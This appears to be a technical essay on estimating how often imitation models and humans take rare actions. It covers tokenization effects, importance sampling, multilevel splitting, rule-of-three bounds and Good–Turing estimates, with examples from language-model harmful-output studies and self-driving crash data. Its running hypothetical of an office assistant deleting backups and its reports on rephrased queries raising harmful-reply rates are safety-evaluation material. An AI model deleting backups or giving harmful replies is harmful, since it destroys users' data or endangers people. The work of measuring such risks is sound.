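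A tester can also underestimate an action's probability by leaving out tokens that extend past the action's end. Suppose the tester wants the probability that the text after "natural language" begins with "processin". Under a Llama 3.2 model, the tokens for that fragment have a probability of about 1 in 74,000. But the token " processing", which also begins with the fragment, has a probability of 0.788. Scoring only the fragment's own tokens would give a probability more than 50,000 times too low.

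### Glitch tokens

Some tokens occur rarely or never in the model's training data, which can happen when developers build the tokenizer from different text. People call them "glitch tokens", and the best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the subject of a 2023 blog post by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents methods for detecting such under-trained tokens automatically.

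A glitch token causes problems for an imitator as both input and output. When the string appears in the context, the tokenizer converts it into a token whose meaning the model has had little chance to learn, so the probabilities that follow may have no relation to what a person would do next. When a person would write the string, the model may give its standard token almost no probability, because training has mostly pushed that token's logit down. Most of the string's probability may then lie on sequences of smaller, familiar tokens, which an evaluator who scores only the standard token will miss. Testers should check these strings separately, because good results on other text don't show how well the model handles them.

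### Converting to characters or bytes

One remedy for boundary effects is to compute the probability of the next character or byte instead of the next token. This means finding every token sequence that covers the text so far, including those whose last token extends beyond the text, and adding up their probabilities for each possible next byte. For "Hello wor", the sum for "l" includes the probability of [Hello, world], so "l" gets the correct probability.

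Doing this for all sequences is impractical. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an exact method, but Hayase and colleagues calculate that for 100 characters of text it would require the model to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens on average. Their method, ByteSampler, requires about 24, less than one more than the ordinary tokenized text contains. It needs so few because it counts only standard sequences, which all begin with the same tokens and branch only near the end of the text.

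With ByteSampler, OLMo2-1B predicted the next character of English text with a loss of 0.87 bits, close to the original token model's 0.85 bits per character. When the text was cut at an arbitrary character and tokenized as usual, the loss was 6.94 bits. In Xu and colleagues' repetition task, Qwen3-32B scored 100 percent in Chinese, German and code with ByteSampler. It scored between 83 and 99 percent with "token healing", an older method that removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model regenerate its text.

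The slowdown depends on how much of the text needs the conversion. Correcting only the end of the prompt did not measurably slow Llama-3.1-8B down. Generating all 512 bytes of a reply one at a time took 13.7 seconds instead of 2.85.

ByteSampler leaves out non-standard token sequences, so it does not give the exact q of an ordinary sampler that can emit them. For the command "purge", it would miss [pur, ge] and [p, urge]. Temperature and truncation also affect bytes differently than tokens, so a tester who wants the deployed system's q has to apply the system's settings to the token probabilities before adding up the probabilities of the sequences.

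### Tokens for movements

Imitators that drive cars or control robots often need tokens for continuous quantities, such as a steering angle or the position of a joint. A common solution is to divide each quantity's range into bins and treat each bin as a token. Unlike text tokenization, which preserves every string, binning loses information, and it can do so in the parts of the range where human actions are rare.

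If a developer divides steering angles from −90 to 90 degrees into 256 bins, each bin is about 0.7 degrees wide. If the controller always steers to the middle of the chosen bin, the car cannot make a 0.2-degree correction. Human drivers make such corrections constantly, so the imitator has to replace them with no movement or a small jerk. The limits of the range matter more. If the developer chose them to cover the middle 98 percent of recorded angles, so that a few outliers would not make every bin wider, the remaining 2 percent end up in the outermost bins. An emergency swerve of 150 degrees enters the training data as one of about 90. The imitator gives the real manoeuvre a probability of zero and overestimates the probability of the weaker one, which may not avoid the obstacle.

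Binning also creates combinations of actions that nobody performs. A robot arm with seven controlled quantities and 256 bins for each has 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible commands at every step. Human demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of these commands, but the imitator assigns some probability to all of them.

The problem is much worse if the model predicts each quantity independently. For example, people might reach around an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, turning two joints one way to go left and both the other way to go right. A model that gets each joint's probabilities exactly right but samples the joints independently will turn them in opposite directions half the time. No person does that, and the arm may hit the obstacle. The model can learn how the joints move together if it predicts the second joint's turn from the first, as a language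 model predicts each token from the ones before it.

Comparing exact angles would be misleading. The imitator can only produce the 256 bin centres, and a human driver almost never produces exactly one of those angles, so the two distributions would look completely different under a sufficiently precise test even if the car drove just like a person.

A tester should therefore define an action by its effect in the world, such as "the assistant deletes the backups" or "the car leaves its lane", and compare p and q for that effect. For humans, the tester counts how often people bring about the effect, whatever words or movements they use. For the imitator, the tester adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that encode any command or movement with that effect. If there are too many to list, the tester can run the imitator repeatedly, decode its output and count how often the effect occurs,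 which automatically includes every encoding.

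## Measuring the imitator's own rare-action probabilities

The simplest way to estimate the probability of an effect is to run the imitator n times and count how often the effect occurs. If the true probability is q, the expected count is nq and its standard deviation is about √(nq), so the estimate's relative error is about 1/√(nq). A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 occurrences. For the harmful action in example (a), with q = 1 in a million, that takes about 100 million runs in a single context. A tester who stops after a million runs has a 37 percent chance of seeing no occurrences.

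When an effect covers too many actions to list and add up, statisticians have methods that need far fewer runs than counting does.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws actions from a different distribution, the proposal g, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. Let E be the set of all actions that count as the event. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(a) gives

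q(E) = Σ q(a) = Σ g(a) × q(a)/g(a), with both sums over the actions in E.

The last expression is an average over draws from g, so the tester can estimate it from n such draws:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(aᵢ)

Here the weight w(a) is q(a)/g(a) if a belongs to E, and zero otherwise. The estimate is correct on average provided that g gives some probability to every action in E that the imitator can take. Its variance is

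(1/n) × [Σ q(a)²/g(a) − q(E)²], again with the sum over E.

The sum becomes large if g(a) is much smaller than q(a) for some actions in E. The ideal proposal draws only actions in E, in the same relative proportions as the imitator: g(a) = q(a)/q(E). Every draw then has weight q(E), so the variance is zero and a single draw is enough. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires q(E), the quantity being estimated, but a practical proposal should resemble it.

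Suppose the office assistant has two ways of deleting the backups. It types a command with probability 0.2 in a million and writes a script with probability 0.8 in a million, so q(E) is 1 in a million. The table compares three proposals with 1,000 draws each.

| | Even | Lopsided | Misses scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a command under g | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a script under g | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.00000008 |
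| Weight of a command | 0.000002 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000004 |
| Weight of a script | 0.000002 | 0.000008 | 10 |
| Typical estimate, in millionths | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Standard error that the tester calculates, in millionths | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| True standard error, in millionths | 0.03 | 0.07 | 89 |

The even proposal makes both routes 500,000 times as likely. With it, 100 draws are enough to reach a 10 percent error, which takes 100 million draws with plain sampling. The lopsided proposal favours the wrong route but still works well.

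The last proposal takes nine tenths of its draws from a model that never writes scripts and, to avoid probabilities of zero, a tenth from the unmodified imitator. In nearly every run, the tester sees about 500 commands and no scripts, and reports 0.2 in a million with the smallest standard error in the table. The true value is five times as high. If the human probability were 1 in 100 million, the tester would calculate an overestimation ratio of 20 instead of 100.

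This estimate is still correct on average, but only because a script turns up in about one run in 12,500. In that run, the script's weight of 10 pushes the estimate to about 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times too high. The standard error doesn't reveal this problem because it is calculated from the same draws that missed the scripts. Comparing several proposals built in different ways gives some protection, provided that at least one of them samples the missing route.

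### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal. Instead it needs a score s that measures how close a run has come to the event, and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, … L_K, where reaching L_K means that the event has happened. A run that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so the probability of the event is a product of conditional probabilities:

q(E) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

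A probability of one in a million is the product of six factors of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The tester starts with N runs, discards those below the first threshold and copies the survivors until there are N again. The tester then changes the copies at random so that they differ, using a rule that keeps them above the threshold and otherwise preserves the original distribution. The share of these runs that reaches the next threshold is the estimate of the next factor. If the runs at each level were independent, 5,400 per level, or about 32,000 in all, would give a relative error of 10 percent. Copies of the same survivor resemble each other, so reaching that error takes more runs.

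For the office assistant, the thresholds might be opening the backup server, listing the backups and typing a deletion command. Splitting works badly if some deletions come without warning. Runs that look ordinary until their last step have low scores, so the tester discards most of them early. The estimate can then be too low, for the same reason as with a bad proposal.

### Rare contexts and rare actions

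An action can be rare because people or models seldom take it in any context, or because the contexts that lead to it seldom arise. If d(x) is the probability that context x arises, the overall probability of action a is

Σ d(x) × q(a | x), with the sum over all contexts.

Two imitators could have the same overall probability of taking a harmful action, 1 in a million, and still need different tests. The first takes the action with that probability in every context, while the second takes it with certainty in one context in a million and never elsewhere. Repeated sampling in an ordinary context would eventually reveal the first imitator's harmful behaviour but never the second's, so a tester has to search through contexts to find the latter. A quantilizer can make the first imitator's action far more likely in every context, whereas the second is already certain to act in its one bad context.

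### Experiments on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs would make a model output a particular rare token. Their models always output the most probable next token, so whether the target token appeared depended only on the input. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which Wu and Hilton had estimated beforehand from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

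Two of their methods use importance sampling, drawing inputs from distributions that favour those likely to trigger the target token. Another extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It records the final activations for many random inputs and splits each record into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent, so it can pair every first part with every remainder, turning 65,536 records into over 4 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

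The importance-sampling methods did best, the recombination method came next, and all of them beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. Like tail fidelity, this score depends only on a ratio, but it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

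Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because search cannot always succeed. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability.

Jones and colleagues combined both sources of rarity in 2025. They measured the probability that the model would respond to each query in a test set with a certain undesirable behaviour, then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let Q(n) be the threshold that this probability exceeds for one query in n. For many distributions, −ln Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n once n is large, so its plot against n on logarithmic axes is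 close to a straight line, which can be extended to larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 1 in 9 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 160,000. Then −ln Q is about 16 for the first probability and 12 for the second, so it falls by a quarter when the number of queries increases tenfold. If that pattern continues, −ln Q will be about 9 for 10,000 queries and 6.75 for 100,000, so the worst query among 100,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 850 attempts.

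Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in each test set and extrapolated over up to three orders of magnitude more queries. In their main test on harmful instructions, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries, was too low 72 percent of the time. The line's forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, the 28 percent that were not within a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

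Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific sentence, which the model can compute directly, rather than the total probability of all harmful replies. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If an imitator behaves badly only in a kind of context missing from the test set, the ten highest values will not show it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to measuring q(a | x). It fixes the query and estimates how often the model's random replies are harmful. One reply per query is not enough to measure this. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most probable token, but 74 percent of the queries produced at least one harmful reply when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies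 for each.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of draws. Their proposal was a modified version of the same model that misbehaves more often but otherwise stays close to the original. They chose among versions by estimating which came nearest to the ideal proposal. The results matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws, whereas plain sampling with that many draws would find no misbehavior 95 percent of the time.

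Their check is weak for the rarest replies. The brute-force figures come from 10,000 draws, so a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only about once, and the comparison leaves out queries for which brute force found no occurrences. Some of the estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4 on one query, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes distort the estimate more when harmful replies are rarer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the estimate will settle near 1 in 10,000 even when the true probability is 1 in a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer testing its own imitator would have.

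Angell and colleagues then had a language model rephrase each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one query, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from 1.3 in 10 million to 0.28 with the worst rephrasing, a factor of about two million. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but plain sampling confirmed that the worst rephrasings produce harmful replies after far fewer samples. A precise value of q for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to q for another. The overestimation ratio also changes with the wording, unless the probability of the human behaviour changes by the same factor.

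Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reuse Wu and Hilton's small models and random inputs, and apply multilevel splitting to the activations. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. They vary the copies using a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to the activations from ordinary inputs.

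The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalised. When underestimates and overestimates by the same factor were penalised about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Under Wu and Hilton's score, which penalises underestimates much more, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. For someone checking whether an imitator takes a harmful action too often, underestimating q is the more dangerous error because it can hide the problem. But an estimate with an upward bias is poor evidence that q exceeds p.

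The importance-sampling methods that had performed best in 2024 often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's results with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities, which also removed the zeros. Testers don't have the true probabilities in practice, so Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, which seems the fairer comparison.

The activations that Parulekar and Liu's method reaches may not correspond to any possible text, and its fitted distribution can be wrong in the tail, which is the part that matters. At a probability of 1 in a billion, even the reference probabilities are based on about four occurrences, so their relative error is 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu present the method as a diagnostic, not a way to certify a model. Nobody knows whether the results hold for models with more than four layers.

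### Simulated traffic and crash records

All these experiments check one estimate of q against another. In traffic, researchers can also compare a simulator's rare events with records of real human driving, because police reports document crashes over a very large amount of driving.

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to imitate drivers at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, their complete system produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with a recorded human rate of 1.21.

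This looks like excellent tail fidelity, but the researchers had tuned the system to produce it. The imitation network reproduced normal driving well and could crash unrealistically often, because its training data contained so few dangerous situations. Yan and colleagues therefore added a component that looks for a collision in the network's next predicted movements. With a certain probability it lets the collision happen, and otherwise a second network changes the movements to avoid it. The researchers set this probability by repeated simulation:

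new acceptance probability = old acceptance probability × recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate

They then adjusted it separately for each type of crash, such as rear-end or sideswipe. The agreement in crash rate and crash type therefore shows that the correction works, but does not show that imitation had learned the right probabilities. Crash severity is better evidence, because it also resembled the police records and the researchers did not tune for it.

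Later work from the same research group has the same limitation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulated urban traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan records from 2016 to 2021. *Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper on methods, explains that each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, which can cause a crash. The researchers scale the probabilities of such errors up or down, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of crash types matches the records. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), states that the calibration used the same Michigan data as the comparison.

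*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses the real distribution of crash types to guide its generator, then compares generated and real crashes by total variation distance. This comparison covers only the mix of crashes, so a simulator could pass it and still crash 100 times too often. A stronger test would be to tune a simulator on one set of roads, then use it to predict the crash rate on others before looking at their records.

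Importance sampling greatly reduces the amount of simulation needed to estimate accident rates. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* describes a highway test in which simulated drivers near the vehicle behave more dangerously than usual, and reports that reweighting the results gave equally accurate accident rates multiple orders of magnitude faster. Liu and colleagues used this approach to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. The weight of each test run is a product over time steps. Each factor is a manoeuvre's probability under the model of human drivers, divided by its probability in the more dangerous version. The reweighted crash rate is therefore unbiased for traffic made up of modelled drivers, but if the model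 gives a certain swerve ten times its real human probability, the weights carry that error into the crash rate.

### Staging rare situations for people

None of these methods can measure p directly. Importance sampling would need people who behave more dangerously than usual, along with the ratio between each action's normal probability and its probability among those people. The normal probability is the unknown quantity itself. Splitting would need hundreds of fresh decisions from the same moment, which nobody can get from a person. Extreme value extrapolation, in the form that Jones and colleagues use, starts from a probability for each context, and one person's single decision gives only a yes or a no. (How large a human rate a finite record can rule out is a separate calculation.)

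Researchers can put people into a rare situation on purpose, for instance in a driving simulator. This helps when the situation is rare but the action is fairly common within it. If people take an action one time in 100 in some very rare situation, staging that situation for 1,000 people should produce about ten occurrences, enough to estimate that rate to within roughly a third. The tester then needs a separate estimate of how often the situation arises in ordinary life. Staging does not help if people take the action one time in 100 million in every situation.

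Staging also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Participants know that someone is watching and that a simulated crash will not hurt them. They may expect an emergency from the start, and they certainly will after the first one. They also arrive without the hours of boredom or tiredness that often precede a real mistake. Some of these effects make rare errors less likely and others make recklessness more likely, so the direction of the bias is unclear. *The influence of achievement goals on objective driving behavior* notes that simulator results are sometimes difficult to apply to normal driving, and describes how researchers have instead installed recorders in volunteers' own cars.

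Recording real driving avoids most of this distortion but yields very few rare events. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses data from an American study that followed 100 cars for a year. From about 2 million miles of driving, the researchers extracted 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. That is still about 34 crashes per million miles, some 11 times the Michigan rate that Liu and colleagues use. The two records differ in drivers, places and years, and also in what they count as a crash. The 100-car study includes any collision with a vehicle, object, person or animal, even minor ones that drivers might never report to the police. An imitator that crashed 34 times per million miles would have an overestimation ratio of about 1 against the 100-car data and about 11 against the Michigan data.

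## How much human data it takes to bound one rare action

Suppose a company has a record of n decisions by its office staff, and nobody in it deleted the backups. The true human probability may still be above zero, but the record limits how high it can be. If people delete the backups with probability p and every decision is independent of the others, the chance of a record with no deletions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the smaller this chance becomes, and it reaches 5 percent when

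p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an action does not occur in n independent decisions, 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on its probability. If the true probability were higher, we would see n decisions without the action less than 5 percent of the time. The approximation is good even for small n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) note in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that it gives 15 percent for n = 20, while the exact value is 14 percent.

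They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed zero mortality for new keyhole operations. In about a dozen published series, no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. By the rule of three, the true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 for one series and 12 in 100 for another, because the series were small.

### When there are a few sightings

If the record contains k sightings, the usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the probability at which k or more sightings would have a 2.5 percent chance, and its upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer would. Both follow from the binomial formula for the chance of exactly j sightings:

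P(j) = [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Scholz (2007) explains that such bounds are "exact" because they cover the true value with at least the stated probability.

For rare actions in large records, each limit is very nearly a fixed number divided by n. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, gives spreadsheet formulas for these numbers: 0.5 × CHISQ.INV.RT(0.975, 2k) for the lower limit and 0.5 × CHISQ.INV.RT(0.025, 2(k + 1)) for the upper limit.

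| Sightings | Lower limit | Upper limit | Limits as multiples of the estimate k/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7/n | – |
| 1 | 0.025/n | 5.6/n | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24/n | 7.2/n | 0.12 to 3.6 |
| 8 | 3.5/n | 15.8/n | 0.43 to 2.0 |
| 25 | 16.2/n | 36.9/n | 0.65 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 81.4/n | 121.6/n | 0.81 to 1.2 |

The first row has 3.7 rather than 3 because the interval reserves 2.5 percent for errors on each side. With no sightings, the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong, so a tester may put the whole 5 percent on the upper side and get 3/n. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, discusses whether to do this. The tester should choose before seeing the data, since the choice can change a borderline result.

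Eight observations of an action are about enough to estimate its rate to within a factor of two with 95% confidence. The logarithm of a count k has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√k, and 1.96/√k is about ln 2 when k is 8. The exact interval is slightly wider on the low side.

### The harmful action in example (a)

Three million human decisions with no deletions give an upper bound of 1 in a million on the human rate, which is enough to reject the imitator's rate as the human one. The test is likely to succeed, because at the true human rate of 1 in 100 million, that many decisions have a 97 percent chance of containing no deletions. The 1.4 million decisions behind the Chiron model would be too few, because they would give a bound of about 2 in a million.

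Rejecting the imitator's rate shows only that the overestimation ratio is above 1. To show that the ratio is at least 100, the tester must lower the upper bound on the human rate to 1 in 100 million, which takes 300 million decisions without a deletion. But if the human rate is exactly 1 in 100 million, a record of that length would contain three deletions on average, and would have only a 5 percent chance of containing none. The test would therefore nearly always fail to show that the ratio is at least 100, even though it is.

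Estimating the human rate to within a factor of two would take about 800 million decisions. If an employee makes 100 recorded decisions on each of 250 working days a year, that is 32,000 years of work. Only decisions made in the context under test should count toward n, so the total number of recorded decisions needed is much larger.

A record with no sightings also cannot show that the imitator is accurate. It gives an upper bound on p, and therefore a lower bound on q/p, but p could be arbitrarily close to zero, which would make the ratio arbitrarily large. An upper bound on the ratio requires at least one sighting. One sighting in 300 million decisions would put the ratio between about 54 and 12,000, and eight in 800 million would put it between about 51 and 230.

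### Many actions at once

A tester with a list of 10,000 harmful actions cannot use 3/n for each of them, because each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, and as many as 500 might be. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent among the actions. For m actions, each bound becomes

−ln(0.05/m)/n

For a list of m = 10,000 actions, the bound is about 12/n, so rejecting a rate of 1 in a million takes 12 million human decisions instead of the three million needed for a single action. The bound grows slowly with m and is only about 17/n for a million actions. But the tester has to write the list before looking at the record, because someone who picks an action because it is missing from the record has in effect tested every action that might have been missing.

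The correction needs little extra data only because the rates being tested stay the same. If the spurious probability of example (b) is spread over a million actions, the imitator gives each one a rate of 1 in 10 billion, and rejecting that rate for all of them would take about 170 billion human decisions. But if the tester can describe all of these actions with one rule, such as "replies that are not in any language", they can be counted as a single class. The imitator's probability for the class is 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 human decisions with no such reply are enough to reject it.

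The tester has to count the class directly and not add up separate bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities from the rule of three. With three million decisions and no sightings, adding 10,000 bounds of 1 in a million gives 1 in 100 for the class, while counting the class directly gives 1 in a million. (Estimating the total for everything unseen, including actions nobody can describe, is a separate problem.)

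Grouping can also hide an important error. Suppose the class is "deletes files that should be kept", and people do this once in 10,000 decisions. If the imitator matches them on everything in the class except deleting backups, its 100-fold overestimate for backups raises the class total by only 1 percent. Estimating the human total to within 1 percent takes about 38,000 observed deletions, or 380 million decisions, so grouping barely reduces the data needed. An underestimate elsewhere in the class could also cancel the error completely. Grouping is therefore most useful when the actions in a class are about equally bad and people almost never do any of them.

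### Many decisions by few people

The rule of three assumes independent decisions, but decisions by the same person are usually related. Suppose one person in 2,000 has a grudge against their employer and takes a harmful action in one decision out of 100, while nobody else ever takes it. The overall human rate is then 5 in a million decisions.

Suppose a tester records 1,000 decisions from each of 1,000 people, a million in all, and sees no harmful actions. The rule of three gives a bound of 3 in a million, which is below the true rate. There is a 61 percent chance that none of the 1,000 people has the trait, so a "95 percent" bound would be wrong more than half the time. Recording a billion decisions from the same people would make the bound a thousand times lower, but the chance that none of them has the trait would still be 61 percent.

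For the trait, the sample size is the number of people. With 1,000 people, the tester can conclude only that at most about 3 in 1,000 have it. Ruling out a frequency of 1 in 2,000 takes 6,000 people, each observed for long enough to reveal the trait, perhaps 500 decisions. One decision from each of 600,000 people would also be enough to rule out the overall rate of 5 in a million, with fewer decisions than the record that failed.

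A common correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. Here ρ is about 0.01, so the million decisions count as about 91,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to 33 in a million. But nobody can estimate ρ for an action from a record in which it never occurs. A tester who won't guess ρ has to assume the worst case, in which some people always take the action and the rest never do, which raises the bound to 3 in 1,000. The same problem arises with people who share a workplace, a manager or a set of instructions.

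### Errors that more data does not remove

Large records take a long time to collect, and people change in the meantime. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that deaths per 100 million miles on American roads rose from 1.11 to 1.37 in 2020–21, partly because some people drove more dangerously during the pandemic. A 23 percent change hardly matters when testing whether an imitator is wrong by a factor of 100. But some rare actions depend on circumstances that can change completely. If the company's record was made when ordinary staff had no access to the backups, it will contain no deletions however long it is, and it can't be used to estimate how often staff who have access now delete them.

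Labelling mistakes also limit how low a rate can be measured. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless decision in 100,000 as a deletion of backups. If 300 million decisions include three real deletions, the reviewer will also report about 3,000 false ones, and the measured human rate will be about 1 in 100,000. An imitator that deletes backups once in a million decisions would then seem to do so less often than people do. Checking all the reported deletions by hand helps, but the second check has to be almost perfect, because missing three of the false ones would double the measured rate.

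Missing cases cause the opposite error. If the record captures only a share s of the real occurrences, the bound is 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n. The tester has to learn s from another source. For car crashes, s is fairly high. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. For deleted backups, s could be close to zero, because an employee who destroys the backups on purpose may well delete the logs too.

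### Road safety

The same calculations apply to self-driving cars. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated each mile as a trial and calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that a self-driving car's rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a death. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20 percent requires observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement of 20 percent requires about 11 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to drive these distances.

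Fleets have since grown far beyond that. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the smallest of the three figures. Waymo still considers this too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. For the more common category of crashes that cause serious injury or death, it reports a rate 95 percent below the human benchmark.

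Three cities had no such crashes, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true crash rate in each. The rates are per million miles.

| | Driverless miles | Upper bound from zero crashes | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction for all three cities. The Los Angeles result is strong, but the zero count in Atlanta is compatible with a rate above the human one. In Austin, the upper bound is below the human rate if calculated as 3/n but above it if calculated as 3.7/n, which gives 0.175.

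The result also depends on how crashes are grouped. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury is 82 percent below the benchmark, but the reduction is 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections and only 48 percent for front-to-rear collisions. As a result, front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies this mix of crash types separately from the overall rate.

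As in the 100-car study, the crash rate depends heavily on what counts as a crash. IIHS researchers took the reports that several driverless-car companies had filed with the federal government and removed duplicates, then about a quarter of the remaining incidents, such as those off public roads. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the 736 crashes left to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had such crashes 68 percent less often than people did. Comparing all 736 crashes with police records would have made driverless cars look several times worse.

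The IIHS comparison used 222 billion miles of human driving, so only the machine's rate was poorly known. Waymo shows that once the human record exceeds about 100 million miles, enlarging it further barely narrows the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample. For an imitator, the smaller sample is the human one, and more runs of the model don't make up for it. Few rare actions are recorded as thoroughly as police and insurers record crashes.

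A self-driving car developer wants to show that its cars crash less often than human drivers, and enough miles without a crash can show that. But someone testing an imitator wants to show that its rate of an action is close to the human rate. That requires observing people take the action, however many times the imitator has run.

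## Estimating the probability of human actions never observed

The rule of three limits the probability of one action that a tester has named in advance. It does not work for everything a record leaves out, because nobody can list all of those actions. Their total human probability is the missing mass:

M = Σ p(a), over all actions a that do not appear in the record

A tester can estimate this sum from the record alone, even though every term in it is unknown. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, trace the problem to Alan Turing and Irving Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

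### The Good–Turing estimate

Take a record of n independent human decisions in the same context. Hide one decision and check whether the same action appears among the other n − 1. The hidden decision is a fresh draw from the human distribution, so the chance that its action is absent from the others is the missing mass of those n − 1 decisions. Now do this for every decision in turn and work out how often the hidden action was absent. That happens only when an action occurs exactly once in the full record, so

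Good–Turing estimate = (number of actions that occur exactly once) / n

An action with probability p occurs exactly once in n decisions with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and summing over all actions gives the estimate's expected value, Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 decisions. On average, the estimate exceeds the missing mass after all n decisions by at most 1/n.

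Suppose a record contains 100,000 demonstrations and 4,000 actions occur in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate gives about a 4 percent chance that the next human decision will be an action the record does not contain.

### Comparing the imitator with the estimate

The tester can calculate the total probability that the imitator assigns to actions outside the record by summing q(a) over the distinct observed actions and subtracting the sum from one. The tester can also estimate it by sampling from the imitator and finding the share of samples that are not in the record. With 100,000 samples, a 4 percent share can be estimated to within about 0.12 percentage points.

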